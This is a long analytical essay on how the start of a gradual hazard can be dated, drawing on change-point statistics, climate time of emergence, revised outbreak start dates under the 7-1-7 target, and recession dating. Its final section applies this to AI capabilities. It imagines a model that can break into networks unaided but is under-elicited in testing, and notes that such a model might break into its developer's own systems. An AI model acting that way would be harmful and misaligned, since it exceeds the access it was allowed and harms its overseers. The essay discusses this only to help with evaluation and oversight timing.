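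## How precisely the start of a gradual change can be located

A preset threshold makes most sense if a gradual hazard has no start to find. People who prefer to count from emergence can reply that it may well have one, which better data would reveal. Statisticians have worked on a version of this question since the 1950s, in a field called change-point detection. Their results can be used to estimate the likely error in a start date.

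### A true date, by assumption

Xie, Zou and colleagues set out the standard problem in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021). Observations arrive one at a time, and their probability distribution changes at an unknown date, called the change point. The analyst wants to raise an alarm soon after the change point without too many false alarms.

The best-known method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It gives each observation x a score called the log-likelihood ratio:

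score = ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

Here f₁(x) is how probable x would be after the change, and f₀(x) is how probable it would be before. The analyst keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a preset threshold. For example, suppose a district averages 50 cases of a disease a week, with a standard deviation of 10, and an analyst is watching for a jump to 60. A week with 50 cases scores −0.5, a week with 60 scores +0.5 and a week with 70 scores +1.5. Ordinary weeks tend to lower the total toward zero, while a lasting jump to 60 raises it by an average of half a point a week.

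A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it would have set off a false alarm at observation 112.

Albert Shiryaev and Gary Lorden later proposed different criteria for a good method. Shiryaev treated the change point as random and looked for the shortest average delay at a given probability of a false alarm. Lorden wanted a guarantee that held for the worst possible change point and the most misleading earlier data, and he showed that Page's method comes close to the best achievable when false alarms are rare. Both assumed that a true change point exists and measured the delay from it, so a health ministry can use their theory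 to estimate how long detection should take only if the hazard has a start.

### How long a slow rise stays hidden

Most classical results concern a sudden jump. In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) allowed the change to keep growing after it begins. They found that the detection delay is roughly the time the expected total score, which can be thought of as evidence, takes to reach the alarm threshold. A threshold of ln 100, about 4.6, keeps false alarms at least 100 weeks apart on average.

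For weekly data with standard deviation σ, the evidence after t weeks is easy to work out. A jump of size δ adds δ²/(2σ²) every week. If the average instead rises by β a week, it is βi above the baseline in week i, so that week adds β²i²/(2σ²). Summing over the weeks gives:

- jump: δ²t / (2σ²)
- steady rise: about β²t³ / (6σ²)

Setting each of these equal to ln 100 and solving for t gives the delay. In the district with 50 cases a week and σ = 10:

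| What happens to the weekly average | In units of σ | Weeks until the evidence reaches the bar | Average by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 50 to 60 | jump of 1σ | 9 | 60 |
| Rises by 1 case every week | 0.1σ a week | 14 | 64 |
| Rises by 1 case every two weeks | 0.05σ a week | 22 | 61 |
| Rises by 1 case every ten weeks | 0.01σ a week | 65 | 57 |

The slowest rise takes well over a year to detect. It is also the mildest when detected, so a long delay in detecting a slow hazard isn't necessarily dangerous. A district that relied on these counts alone would exceed a seven-day limit in every row, even with perfect analysts.

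Raising the threshold adds less delay when the hazard rises gradually than when it jumps. Raising it to ln 1,000, so that false alarms are at least 1,000 weeks apart on average, lengthens the delay from 9 weeks to 14 for the jump, but only from 14 to 16 for the fastest rise. This is because the later weeks of a rise provide much more evidence than the early ones.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the noise is normally distributed and independent from week to week, with the same σ throughout, and that the analyst knows the baseline and the size or slope of the change in advance. Real case counts tend to cluster, and nobody knows the slope of a new hazard beforehand. Liang and colleagues handle an unknown growth rate by trying a range of rates and using the one that fits best, but this makes it easier to mistake noise for a change. The formula for the delay is also an approximation,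 which improves as the bar gets higher.

### Dating the start in hindsight

A late alarm doesn't rule out an accurate start date, because a reviewer can look back through the records to estimate when the rise began. Researchers have given this separate problem less attention. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, point out that an alarm indicates only that a change may have happened, not when. They developed a way to calculate a set of plausible start dates from the data available at the alarm. It works with any alarm method, but it assumes an abrupt change, and for most alarm methods its guarantee holds only if the alarm was real. They also proved that this condition is unavoidable for any alarm method that is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

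For a steady rise, a reviewer can fit a straight line to the weeks since the rise began and see where it meets the baseline. With T weeks of data, the standard error of the line's height at its starting end is about 2σ/√T. Dividing by the slope turns an error in height into an error in time:

standard error of the start date ≈ 2σ / (β√T)

If cases rise by 0.1σ a week for a year, the standard error of the estimated start is 2 × 10 / √52, or about 2.8 weeks, so a 95% confidence interval extends more than five weeks either side of the estimate. At half the slope, the standard error doubles to 5.5 weeks. When the alarm goes off in week 14, only 14 weeks of the rise have been observed, and the standard error is about 5.3 weeks even at 0.1σ a week.

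The standard error shrinks slowly as the record gets longer. It reaches one week only after 400 weeks, nearly eight years, and few hazards rise in a straight line for that long. The formula also assumes that the reviewer knows the baseline exactly. Estimating the baseline from one year of earlier records raises the standard error from 2.8 weeks to 3.1, so a good baseline matters less here than a long record of the rise.

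Do, Do and McKinley (2026) proved a more general result of this kind in *Consistency of penalized maximum likelihood estimation for multidimensional change-in-velocity detection*. Their method finds every point at which a series made of straight segments changes slope, and the number of changes need not be known in advance. With n observations in a fixed period, the error in the dates shrinks about as fast as 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many observations. *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* (2026) reports that the error for a jump shrinks like 1/n, so halving it takes only twice as many.

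That advantage comes from observing more often. Observing for longer after a jump does little, because only the observations close to the jump help to date it. Even an abrupt start can be hard to date if the jump is small. When the levels before and after are known, the best estimate picks exactly the right week about 86% of the time for a jump of 3σ, but only 28% of the time for a jump of 1σ.

Observing more often helps only if the extra observations contain new information. A clinic that splits its weekly total into seven daily counts has the same patients in smaller, noisier groups, which would hardly improve the estimate of when a months-long rise began. Testing more patients or adding more clinics would improve the estimate.

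The frequency of the data also affects whether a change looks gradual. *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models* (Kaddoura, 2026) notes that a jump looks the same in the data as a steep but continuous climb between two observations. A hazard that takes ten days to reach its new level will usually look like a jump in monthly figures and a slope in daily ones.

### When the rise is not a straight line

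So far the rise has begun with a kink, where a flat line turns into a sloping one. Many hazards probably begin more smoothly. In *Self-Normalization for CUSUM-based Change Detection in Locally Stationary Time Series*, Heinrichs (2025) studied how to find the first departure from the starting level without assuming a shape for the change. He describes the departure at time s after the start as proportional to s^κ, where a larger κ means a smoother start. A jump has κ = 0, a kink has κ = 1, and a rise that grows with the square of time has κ = 2.

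The error of his estimator shrinks roughly like n^(−1/(2κ+2)). Halving the error takes about 4 times as many observations for a jump, 16 times for a kink and 64 times for the squared rise. The squared rise still has a start, which could in principle be located with enough data, but a health ministry that tests 500 patients a month is unlikely to test 32,000 to halve the error.

Assuming a straight line avoids this problem, but only if the assumption is right. Suppose cases really grow with the square of time, from a known baseline, and a reviewer fits a flat line followed by a straight slope. Even with no noise, the best-fitting bend lies 29% of the way from the true start to the end of the data. The estimated start is 15 weeks too late after one year and 30 weeks too late after two, so in this case a longer series makes the estimate worse.

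The reviewer probably wouldn't notice that the line doesn't fit. If cases have climbed by 5.2σ by the end of the first year, as they would in a steady rise of 0.1σ a week, the expected evidence for the curve over the best straight line is only about 1.0, far below the 4.6 needed for an alarm. Two reviewers could therefore fit the same records about equally well and disagree about the start by 15 weeks. The standard error of 2.8 weeks doesn't reflect this disagreement, because it measures only the effect of noise and is calculated as if the shape were known.

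### Exponential growth

Searching for a bend cannot locate the start of a hazard that grows by a constant percentage. For any given curve, the start date depends only on the threshold, as in the malaria outbreak, and multiplying the threshold by k moves the date by log₂k doubling times. If cases double every six months, raising the threshold from 10 cases to 100 makes the start date 3.3 doubling times later, or about 20 months.

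An exponential curve often seems to have a bend where growth "takes off", but the position of the bend depends on the range of the vertical axis. The curve appears to start rising at about 100 cases if the axis goes up to 1,000, but at about 10,000 cases, more than six doublings later, if the axis goes up to 100,000. On a logarithmic axis, the same data form a straight line.

Noise can also make a gradual change seem to have a distinct start. Ordinary variation in the figures hides a growing hazard until it is large enough to stand out. If one country's figures are twice as noisy as its neighbor's, the same hazard will become visible there about one doubling time later. The date when a hazard becomes visible is useful for judging when someone could have noticed it, but that date depends on the surveillance system as much as on the hazard.

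Exponential growth can still have a real start if something else came before it. Liang and colleagues give the example of a pandemic in which daily infections are steady until a new wave begins. An analyst can look for the change point where infections begin to grow. An outbreak that grows from one infected person also has a start, even though its curve has no bend. If new cases have doubled every 7 days and reached 128 a week, counting back seven doublings puts the start 49 days ago. With a doubling time of 8 days, it would be 56 days ago. The true start may lie outside that range because growth is erratic while only a few people are infected, but the reviewer is still estimating the date of a real event.

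The best estimate of the start can also move earlier as data come in. Liang and colleagues give an example with exponential growth and three observations of 1, 0 and 10. After the first two, the best-fitting start is the second observation. The third is so high that growth must have started earlier, so the best-fitting start moves to the first. In the classical problem, with a single jump between two stable levels, later observations never move Page's estimate earlier.

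### How climate scientists date a trend

Climate scientists have the same difficulty with warming, which has no obvious first day in a given region. Many of them date it by its "time of emergence", a narrower term than "emergence" in 7-1-7. *Time of emergence of climate signals* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2012) defines it as the first year in which the signal-to-noise ratio crosses a chosen value, such as 1 or 2. The signal is the warming relative to a reference period (1986–2005 in that paper), and the noise is natural year-to-year variation.

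The reason for using a ratio is practical. Farms, buildings and ecosystems are adapted to the range of temperatures they usually experience, so serious harm is most likely outside that range. A rise of one degree therefore matters more where temperatures hardly vary than where they vary a lot.

The date depends heavily on the ratio chosen as the threshold. If a region warms by r degrees a year and the noise is N degrees, the ratio of warming to noise reaches q after qN/r years. With warming of 0.03°C a year and noise of 0.5°C, that is 17 years for a ratio of 1 and 33 years for a ratio of 2. In the climate models Hawkins and Sutton used, under a mid-range emissions scenario, many tropical regions would pass a ratio of 1 within about a decade of the study and a ratio of 2 before 2030. Many regions outside the tropics would not reach 2 until after 2060.

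The definition of noise matters just as much. Some earlier studies measured the variability of 20-year averages, which is smaller than that of single years. If the years were independent, averaging 20 of them would cut the noise by a factor of about 4.5, and the region in the example would reach a ratio of 2 after 7 years instead of 33. Hawkins and Sutton chose single years, and accepted the later dates, because they thought single years were more relevant to people who have to adapt.

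Even with the definitions settled, the 15 models gave dates spanning at least 30 years in all three regions that Hawkins and Sutton examined closely, and as much as 60 years in some cases. The models differed in how much warming they predicted and in how much natural variation they produced. As with case counts, slower trends were harder to date. The range was especially wide under the lowest-emissions scenario, because a slower rise spreads out the years in which different models cross the threshold.

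Chance adds another error that better models can't remove. Climate Lab Book, a climate science website, notes that warming can appear to emerge from the noise more than a decade apart in neighboring regions because of the timing of random fluctuations. If the same warming and the same amount of noise had come with differently timed fluctuations, the order might have been different.

Hawkins and Sutton nevertheless regard the time of emergence as a fundamental property of the climate system, with a true value that models can only estimate. That is reasonable once researchers have chosen a signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of noise and a reference period. But the climate doesn't determine whether the ratio should be 1 or 2, so the true value is the date when warming crosses a chosen threshold, not the date when it began.

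Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, make the same choice more openly. They set aside the first moment of change and estimate when the average first departs from its earlier level by an amount large enough to matter. They applied their method, and an older one by Bücher and colleagues, to July minimum temperatures at Australian weather stations, with the years up to 1950 as the baseline:

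| Station and method | 0.5°C | 1.0°C | 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, Bastian and Dette | 1950 | 1972 | 1990 |
| Melbourne, older method | 1968 | 1976 | none found |
| Gunnedah, Bastian and Dette | 1962 | 1973 | 1984 |
| Gunnedah, older method | 1952 | 1955 | none found |

For Melbourne, the newer method gives departure dates from 1950 to 1990, depending on the threshold. The 1950 date may mean only that temperatures had already crossed the threshold when the search began. The two methods' dates for the same threshold at the same station also differ by up to 18 years. A threshold defines what the date refers to, but researchers still have to estimate when a noisy series crossed it.

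Dating when a rise crosses a given level is usually easier than dating when it starts. In the straight-line example, the estimated date of crossing a level halfway up the rise has a standard error of σ/(β√T), half the error for the start. After a year, this is 1.4 weeks. The data on both sides of the crossing help to place it, and the estimate depends much less on the exact shape of the rise in its first few weeks.

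### Hazards with a findable start

The start of a hazard is easiest to find when a single event set it off, such as a first infection or the sale of a contaminated batch of food, because investigators can then use evidence other than case counts. A jump from one stable level to another can also be found, to within a few observations if the jump is large compared with the noise.

When a steady level is followed by a steady rise, the date the rise started will often be uncertain by weeks or months. This is a serious problem if the time limit for responding is seven days, but a minor one if it is a year. Anyone who sets a limit for such a hazard should make it several times longer than the standard error of the start date. Otherwise, whether a response passes or fails could depend on noise in the records.

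If a hazard has grown smoothly for as long as anyone has measured it, the data contain no starting point, so researchers have to use a threshold to set the date.

Antibiotic resistance could belong to either of the last two groups. Suppose the resistant share of some infection held at 2% for years and then began to rise by two percentage points a year, and a laboratory tests 400 samples every quarter. The noise in each quarterly figure is about one percentage point, so after two years of rising resistance the standard error of the start date is roughly four months. Testing 1,600 samples a quarter would reduce it to about two months. But if the share started rising before the laboratory began testing, even 100,000 samples a quarter wouldn't be enough to date the start of the rise.

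## What changes when the start date is revised afterwards

Better records usually improve an estimated start date, but they often turn up after someone has published a response time. The 7-1-7 Alliance warns in its guide to milestone dates that the emergence date "may then change as more is learned and earlier cases are identified".

Backdating can make the record of one outbreak more accurate but make that outbreak harder to compare with others. The effect depends on which date is changed.

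### Earlier cases and earlier records

Suppose a district detects an outbreak on day 20 and tells the authorities the same day. The earliest known patient fell ill on day 14, so detection took 6 days. A month later, an investigator finds a linked patient who fell ill on day 2. The detection time is now 18 days, and the outbreak no longer meets the time limit for detection.

Another outbreak starts on day 0, and a hospital recognizes and reports it on day 30. Someone later finds in a clinic's logbook that a nurse recorded a suspected case on day 5. The first record counts as detection, so detection time falls from 30 days to 5. The other 25 days now count as notification time, because nobody told the authorities until day 30.

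| | Detection (limit 7 days) | Notification (limit 1 day) | Emergence to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outbreak, as first reported | 6 days, met | 0 days, met | 6 days |
| After finding the patient from day 2 | 18 days, missed | 0 days, met | 18 days |
| Second outbreak, as first reported | 30 days, missed | 0 days, met | 30 days |
| After finding the log entry from day 5 | 5 days, met | 25 days, missed | 30 days |

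Both discoveries correct the record. The first disease had been spreading unnoticed since day 2 at the latest. In the second outbreak, the clinic had recognized the disease within five days, but the warning went no further. Without that discovery, the ministry might have paid to train clinicians to recognize the disease.

The log entry doesn't change the total delay, though. A minister who quoted only the detection figure could announce a 25-day improvement that made no difference to any patient. The time from emergence to notification is a useful check because moving the detection date can't alter it.

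A single discovery can also change both the start date and the detection date, because investigators often find early patients through clinic records. Suppose the patient from day 2 visited a clinic on day 4, and the nurse noted a suspected case. Detection then took 2 days and notification took 16.

A threshold fixed in advance only partly protects against backdating. In the malaria example from the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Common questions when evaluating an event against the 7-1-7 target* (2023), suppose the surveillance system had originally shown only 45 of the 78 cases in the week of 17–23 April. Cases would have seemed to pass, one week later, the alert level of 50, and detection would have taken 2 days instead of 9.

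Confirmation dates change least, provided that they record when somebody reported a result. In spring 2020, doctors near Paris retested stored samples and found the COVID-19 virus in one from 27 December 2019, four weeks before France confirmed its first cases. That finding would move the start date four weeks earlier if response time is measured from the date of the sample, but not if it is measured from when officials received a positive result. Using the date of the result seems fairer to the officials, since nobody had a test for the virus in December.

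### Earliest dates that were wrong

An earlier start date isn't always more accurate. Under the first-symptom rule, the emergence date is the earliest of the linked patients' dates, so one patient's mistake can determine it. Suppose five people fell ill on the same day, and their remembered dates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 days. The earliest date will be about 3.5 days too early on average. With 20 such patients, it will be about 5.6 days too early, so interviewing more people can make this error worse.

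The date of the earliest known COVID-19 case has been moved both earlier and later. In January 2020, Chinese authorities dated the first patient's symptoms to 8 December 2019. Later that month, Chaolin Huang and colleagues gave 1 December in the *Lancet*. In March 2021, a joint study by WHO and China returned to 8 December. That November, the biologist Michael Worobey argued in *Science* that the 8 December patient had a dental problem on that date and developed COVID-19 only on the 16th. By his account, the earliest known patient was a seafood seller who fell ill on 11 December.

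A Wuhan hospital reported its first unusual pneumonia cases to the local disease control center on 27 December. The successive start dates give delays of 19, 26, 19 and 16 days before that report. All four exceed a seven-day limit, so the revisions matter more for the history of the outbreak than for judging whether the report was on time.

In 2022 Jonathan Pekar and colleagues, also writing in *Science*, used genetic evidence to estimate that the virus first infected a person around 18 November 2019, with a plausible range from 23 October to 8 December. This is consistent with the seafood seller's date of 11 December, which is when the earliest known patient first had symptoms, not when the first infection occurred.

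The first published start date for West Africa's Ebola epidemic was too early. Sylvain Baize and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2014 that the first suspected patient, a small boy in the Guinean village of Meliandou, had died on 6 December 2013. Later accounts, including *The geography of waiting* (Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues, 2026), put his death on 28 December. WHO received notice of the outbreak on 23 March 2014, so the revision shortened the measured delay from 107 days to 85. Ugwu and colleagues still describe the virus as spreading undetected for more than three months, which fits the old date better than the new one.

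The detection date in Guinea is also open to revision. Baize and colleagues began their account with an alert to the health ministry on 10 March. WHO's later history of the epidemic includes an alert on 24 January, when the head of Meliandou's health post told district officials about five patients with severe, rapidly fatal diarrhea. Investigators suspected cholera. The boy fell ill on 26 December by WHO's account, so detection took 74 days if the March alert counts as the first record and 29 if the January one does. If the January date is used, the 45 days between the alerts count toward the response, because district officials heard at once. The main failure would then be misdiagnosis, since the head of the health post had raised the alarm and investigators had come.

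Researchers have revised the start of the H5N1 bird flu outbreak in US dairy cattle to an earlier date. The US Department of Agriculture announced the first confirmed infections on 25 March 2024. Eric Burrough and colleagues later reported in *Emerging Infectious Diseases* that veterinarians in northern Texas had learned of an unexplained illness in milking cows in February. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Nguyen and colleagues used viral sequences to estimate that the virus had passed from a wild bird to cattle in late 2023. The announcement came four to eight weeks after the veterinarians learned of the illness, but at least 12 weeks after the estimated start.

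### Uganda's 2022 outbreak

In September 2022, Uganda found Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola virus, in a man from Mubende District. Published accounts have since given several versions of when the outbreak began:

| Source | What marks the start | Date | Days to the alert on 17 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 26 September 2022 | The man's first symptoms | 11 September | 6 |
| *Sudan virus disease outbreak in Uganda* | Estimated spread before his case | About three weeks before | About 21 |
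| Kiggundu and colleagues, November 2022 | First probable patient's symptoms | 8 August | 40 |
| Lamorde, September 2023 | Date of emergence | 5 August | 43 |
| Kabami and colleagues, August 2024 | Earliest symptoms in any known patient | 8 August | 40 |

The first version, from WHO's *Ebola Disease caused by Sudan virus* (2022), would have met the seven-day limit. *Sudan virus disease outbreak in Uganda* gives the three-week estimate. In WHO's early *Ebola Virus Disease in Uganda SitRep*, officials placed the district's suspicious deaths in September. But *Outbreak of Ebola Virus Disease Caused by Sudan ebolavirus* (Kiggundu, Ario and colleagues, 2022) lists six community deaths between 13 August and 15 September, which local leaders reported only after the laboratory had confirmed the virus.

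Investigators worked out the August dates from medical records and interviews with health workers and relatives of the dead. According to *An Epidemic Model for Multi-Intervention Outbreaks*, 19 of the 22 probable cases came before the man's case. Kabami, Ario and colleagues (2024) report in *Ebola disease outbreak caused by the Sudan virus in Uganda, 2022* that they never found the person who started the outbreak, and that the clinic where the earliest known patient probably caught the virus had incomplete records. They also think the investigation missed some early patients who survived, partly because only people who had died could count as probable cases. The outbreak therefore probably started before 8 August.

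The 5 August date comes from a slide in Lamorde's *Introduction to 7-1-7* (2023). The slide gives detection on 17 September and a detection time of 46 days, but the two dates are 43 days apart. The slide doesn't explain the 46 days, which may run from 5 August to 20 September, when Uganda declared the outbreak, or from 2 August to 17 September. Ugwu and colleagues list 43 days for the same outbreak, but they count from 8 August to 20 September, so the match with the 43 days between the slide's dates is a coincidence.

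A smaller disagreement, about the detection date, affects whether notification was on time. According to WHO's first notice, the regional hospital isolated the man as a suspected case on 15 September, two days before the detection date on Lamorde's slide. Moving detection to the 15th hardly changes a detection delay of 40 days. But if the authorities first heard on the 17th, notification took two days and exceeded its limit. According to the slide, the hospital called the district response team immediately, so perhaps the notification date should move too, and notification would still be on time.

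If Uganda had made the emergence date final on 26 September 2022, soon after declaring the outbreak, its detection time would have stayed at 6 days. Reviewers would have had little reason to ask why a month of deaths had gone unreported, or why a small private clinic had not reported patients who kept returning with the same symptoms. The earlier start date also led investigators to that clinic, where 18 people who had come for other conditions returned about a week later with symptoms of the virus.

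### A start date that is still moving

The Congolese outbreak of 2026 is harder because investigators haven't settled on a start date. Akem and Oben date the earliest documented symptoms, in a health worker, to 24 April. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes the same health worker as the probable first patient, but also reports undetected spread from the fifteenth week of the year, earlier in April. In August, RFI's *la propagation du virus aurait débuté dès le mois de janvier* reported on a study that put the start in January.

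On 10 August, WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, cited genetic sequencing that suggested the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo began in February. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may have begun in February* (2026) reported this as a possibility, while ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) presented February as the start. The start date was still unsettled five weeks later, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026).

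If the social media alert of 5 May counts as detection, the delay was:

- 11 days from 24 April
- 66 to 93 days from some date in February
- 94 to 124 days from some date in January

The delay exceeds the limit whichever start date is used, but the different dates suggest different problems. A delay of 11 days is only slightly too long, while a delay of three months means that many patients probably passed through clinics without anyone suspecting Ebola. Janabi thought health workers may have mistaken some early infections for malaria or typhoid.

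It isn't clear that a genetic estimate can replace the April date under 7-1-7. The rule for non-endemic diseases is based on when a particular patient first had symptoms, and sequencing doesn't identify that patient. But the Alliance also tells staff to use whatever information is available. The Alliance could remove the ambiguity by asking staff to record the genetic estimate and its range separately, and to reserve the symptom date for patients investigators have identified.

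Moving the start of the Congolese outbreak to February doesn't change Uganda's 2026 score of 6 days, because Kayiwa and colleagues counted from the first confirmed case to cross the border. The 7-1-7 Alliance allows a country to assess the first case in each new location separately, though it wants at least an assessment of the place where the outbreak began.

### Thorough investigators and recent outbreaks

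Two districts could have identical outbreaks and both detect them on day 20. One then searches clinic records and finds a patient from day 2. The other stops searching when it reaches a patient from day 14. The first reports a detection time of 18 days and the second reports 6, so the district that investigated more carefully appears to have taken three times as long.

Thai officials probably asked about first symptoms most often for dangerous diseases, which may have lowered the on-time detection rate for those events. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports on-time detection for 71% of them, compared with 85% of all events. Dangerous diseases may also be harder to recognize, and the published figures don't separate the two explanations.

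The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* recommends honest and non-punitive reviews, which should make officials less reluctant to search for early cases. Reviews will be harder to keep that way where ministers or funders treat the result as a grade. The Alliance also advises caution when comparing places from a few events, because some diseases are easier to detect than others. Another reason for caution is that people search harder for the first case in some places than in others, and collecting more events won't remove that difference.

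Investigators' effort can also distort comparisons between large and small outbreaks. Ugwu and colleagues compare four outbreaks of Ebola and related viruses. Delays of 19 and 25 days preceded outbreaks of 66 and 64 cases, a delay of 43 days preceded one of 164 cases, and the West African delay of 85 days preceded 28,616 cases. They treat the pattern as an illustration, since four outbreaks can't establish a relationship. Larger outbreaks attract more researchers, who are more likely to find an earlier case, so some of the pattern could arise even if the delay had no effect on outbreak size. In West Africa, however, the later research shortened the delay, and the gap between 19 and 85 days is probably too wide for investigators' effort alone to explain.

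Trends over time have a related problem, because investigators have had less time to revise the dates of recent outbreaks. Suppose a country has 100 outbreaks a year, and each at first seems to have taken 6 days to detect. In 40 of them, investigators eventually find a case 12 days earlier. They find half of these cases in the year after the outbreak and the rest in the year after that. At the end of 2026, the figures look like this:

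| Year of outbreak | Start dates revised so far | Detected within 7 days | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 | 60% | 10.8 days |
| 2025 | 20 | 80% | 8.4 days |
| 2026 | 0 | 100% | 6.0 days |

Detection seems to have improved greatly, but only the age of the records has changed. By the end of 2028, the result for 2026 will also have fallen to 60%.

Newly found log entries have the opposite effect. They shorten detection times in older outbreaks and lengthen notification times, so recent outbreaks look slower to detect and faster to notify by comparison. Nobody seems to have counted which kind of revision is more common, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain. It may also differ between countries, depending on whether investigators spend more time interviewing families or reading logbooks.

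In Fieldhouse and colleagues' study of 81 Ugandan outbreaks, there was more time to revise the dates of older outbreaks. The researchers used the earliest reported date for each milestone, or the government's date when sources disagreed, and added dates from publications up to the end of 2022. Someone had almost five years to publish an earlier date for an outbreak in early 2018, but only weeks for one in late 2022. The effect is probably small, since publications supplied only 23 dates. It would be larger in a study that relied mainly on published research.

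Researchers have run into the same problem in nowcasting, which here means estimating current hospital admissions before all the reports have arrived. In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, the teams agreed to judge their estimates against the data available on 8 August 2022, 100 days after the study period ended. But hospitals and health offices kept adding admissions after that date. Nearly all the methods scored worse against later versions of the data, and one that tended to overestimate overtook the combined estimate for the most recent week.

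A later study, *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, used each day's total as it stood 40 days later and ignored subsequent additions, so every date had the same amount of time to be revised. Outbreak reviewers could do the same by calculating every detection time from the emergence date as investigators understood it 180 days after notification. In the invented country above, this would remove the false improvement. Some real discoveries would come too late to count, but the same cutoff would apply to every year's outbreaks.

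### How economists date a recession

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organization, decides when US recessions began and ended. It dates the start of a recession from a peak in economic activity. On 1 December 2008, it announced that the latest peak had come in December 2007, so the recession was already about a year old. The committee publishes both dates, so nobody needs to treat the announcement as the start of the recession.

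Keeping both dates prevents odd conclusions about how quickly the government acted. On 13 February 2008, about two months after the peak and more than nine months before the announcement, President George W. Bush signed a law providing tax rebates. The response time would be negative if measured from the announcement. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had started cutting interest rates in September 2007, before the peak, in response to trouble in the financial markets.

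Neither date shows what officials could see at the time. The government first estimated that the economy grew slightly in the first quarter of 2008, but later revised this to a decline. Judging Congress by the revised figures would mean using information that didn't exist when it voted. To avoid this kind of problem, Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built a "real-time" data set at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, with snapshots of economic statistics as they stood in each quarter since 1965. Researchers can use it to look up the figures that were available in the spring of 2008.

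The recession committee avoids most revisions by waiting until it is confident of the date. It took about four months to announce the February 2020 peak and about 15 months to announce the end of the previous recession. Such delays are acceptable in economic history, but anyone monitoring an outbreak as it happens needs a provisional date, which will probably change.

### Storing the old dates

The form in *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024* has room for only one date per milestone. If staff replace a date, nobody can later distinguish a slow response from a revised start date. A simple remedy is to keep both the first and latest estimates of the emergence date.

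For Uganda in 2022, the two dates would be 11 September and 8 August, giving detection times of 6 and 40 days. The 34-day gap shows how much of the outbreak's history was missing from the first account. If a country's dates usually move by a month, there is also reason to be skeptical of its newest figures.

The first and latest start dates don't always show the revisions made between them. For Uganda, they would leave out the 5 August version, and a reader who found it on the slide could not tell whether someone had withdrawn it or made a mistake. For COVID-19, the first and latest dates are 8 and 11 December, which hides the move to 1 December and back. It would be better to save every version with the day it was entered, its source and the reason for the change.

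How to treat a revised start date depends on why it changed. Finding another patient or correcting a faulty memory improves the estimate of the same event. Switching from first symptoms to a genetic estimate of the first infection changes which event is being dated, so the new date belongs in a separate field. Better methods can also move a date without any new cases, as sequencing may have done in the DRC and stronger testing may do for an AI model's abilities.

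The remedy also leaves open which estimate of the start date to use in the score. If only the first estimate counts, officials lose nothing by searching for earlier cases, but they can benefit from making that estimate hastily. If the latest estimate counts, a careful investigation that finds earlier cases can turn a pass into a fail. Without a rule, a ministry can quote whichever score looks better. Using the estimate at 180 days, and showing the latest one beside it, would make outbreaks of different ages more comparable and still let readers see later corrections.

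Start dates from a careless investigation and a careful one can be compared only if the reports describe the search, including how many clinics investigators checked and whether they found the source. Kabami and colleagues acknowledge that they never identified the first patient, which helps readers judge their 8 August date.

Old versions are hard to reconstruct if nobody saved them. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* reports estimates made without time-stamped copies of the database. Without those copies, the researchers could not identify some reporting delays from the data alone and had to ask the data teams how reporting had changed. Adjusting for the answers made the estimates less biased. Outbreak investigators may have moved to other jobs by the time anyone asks them. If countries began saving their dates now, analysts could measure within a few years how far emergence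 dates usually move, and whether a 180-day version comes late enough to include most of the changes.

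## When an AI capability can be said to begin

Saving every version of a start date helps only if all the versions estimate the date of the same event. For an AI capability, people disagree about which event marks the start, and some doubt that any event does.

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights of a given version stop changing when its training ends, so its skills seem to date from that day. Nobody can yet tell what skills a model has by inspecting its weights, so testers have to give it a task and see what happens. A failure may mean only that they chose the wrong prompt or gave the model poor tools.

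### Six dates for one skill

Suppose a company trains a model that can break into a computer network without human help. In tests before release, the model scores below the pass mark the company had set for this skill, because the testers gave it poor tools. Outside researchers later find a better method, and the company uses it to repeat the test. On 15 July, the company restricts access to the model.

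| Event | Date | Starting point it serves | Days until the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training finishes | 10 January | Emergence | 186 |
| The company releases the model | 1 March | A convenient substitute for emergence | 136 |
| Researchers find a better elicitation method | 20 June | First signal | 25 |
| They demonstrate the skill in public | 5 July | Confirmation | 10 |
| The model first passes the company's test | 8 July | Threshold fixed in advance | 7 |
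| Somebody uses the skill to cause harm | 12 July | Confirmation, at its latest | 3 |

The weights were the same throughout, but the measured delay ranges from 3 days to 186.

People who date a capability from its emergence would choose 10 January, because the skill could have been found from then on. The release date, like the time a sepsis patient arrives at the hospital, is easy to look up, but it leaves out the weeks in which the company's own staff were using the model. Counting from the first harm, like waiting for deaths to confirm a famine, starts the measurement only after some of the damage has been done.

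The order of these events can vary. With better tools in February, the model would have passed the company's test before release, and the company could have acted before any outsider had access.

For misuse by outsiders, there is also a case for 20 June. An outsider needs both access to the model and a method that works, so the danger begins at the later of two dates:

misuse possible = max(release, working method known)

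This rule doesn't suit dangers that can arise without an outsider's involvement, such as a model breaking into the company's own systems. For these, time zero should be when the company first runs the model with enough access to do damage, which may be before training ends.

### Sudden skills and scoring rules

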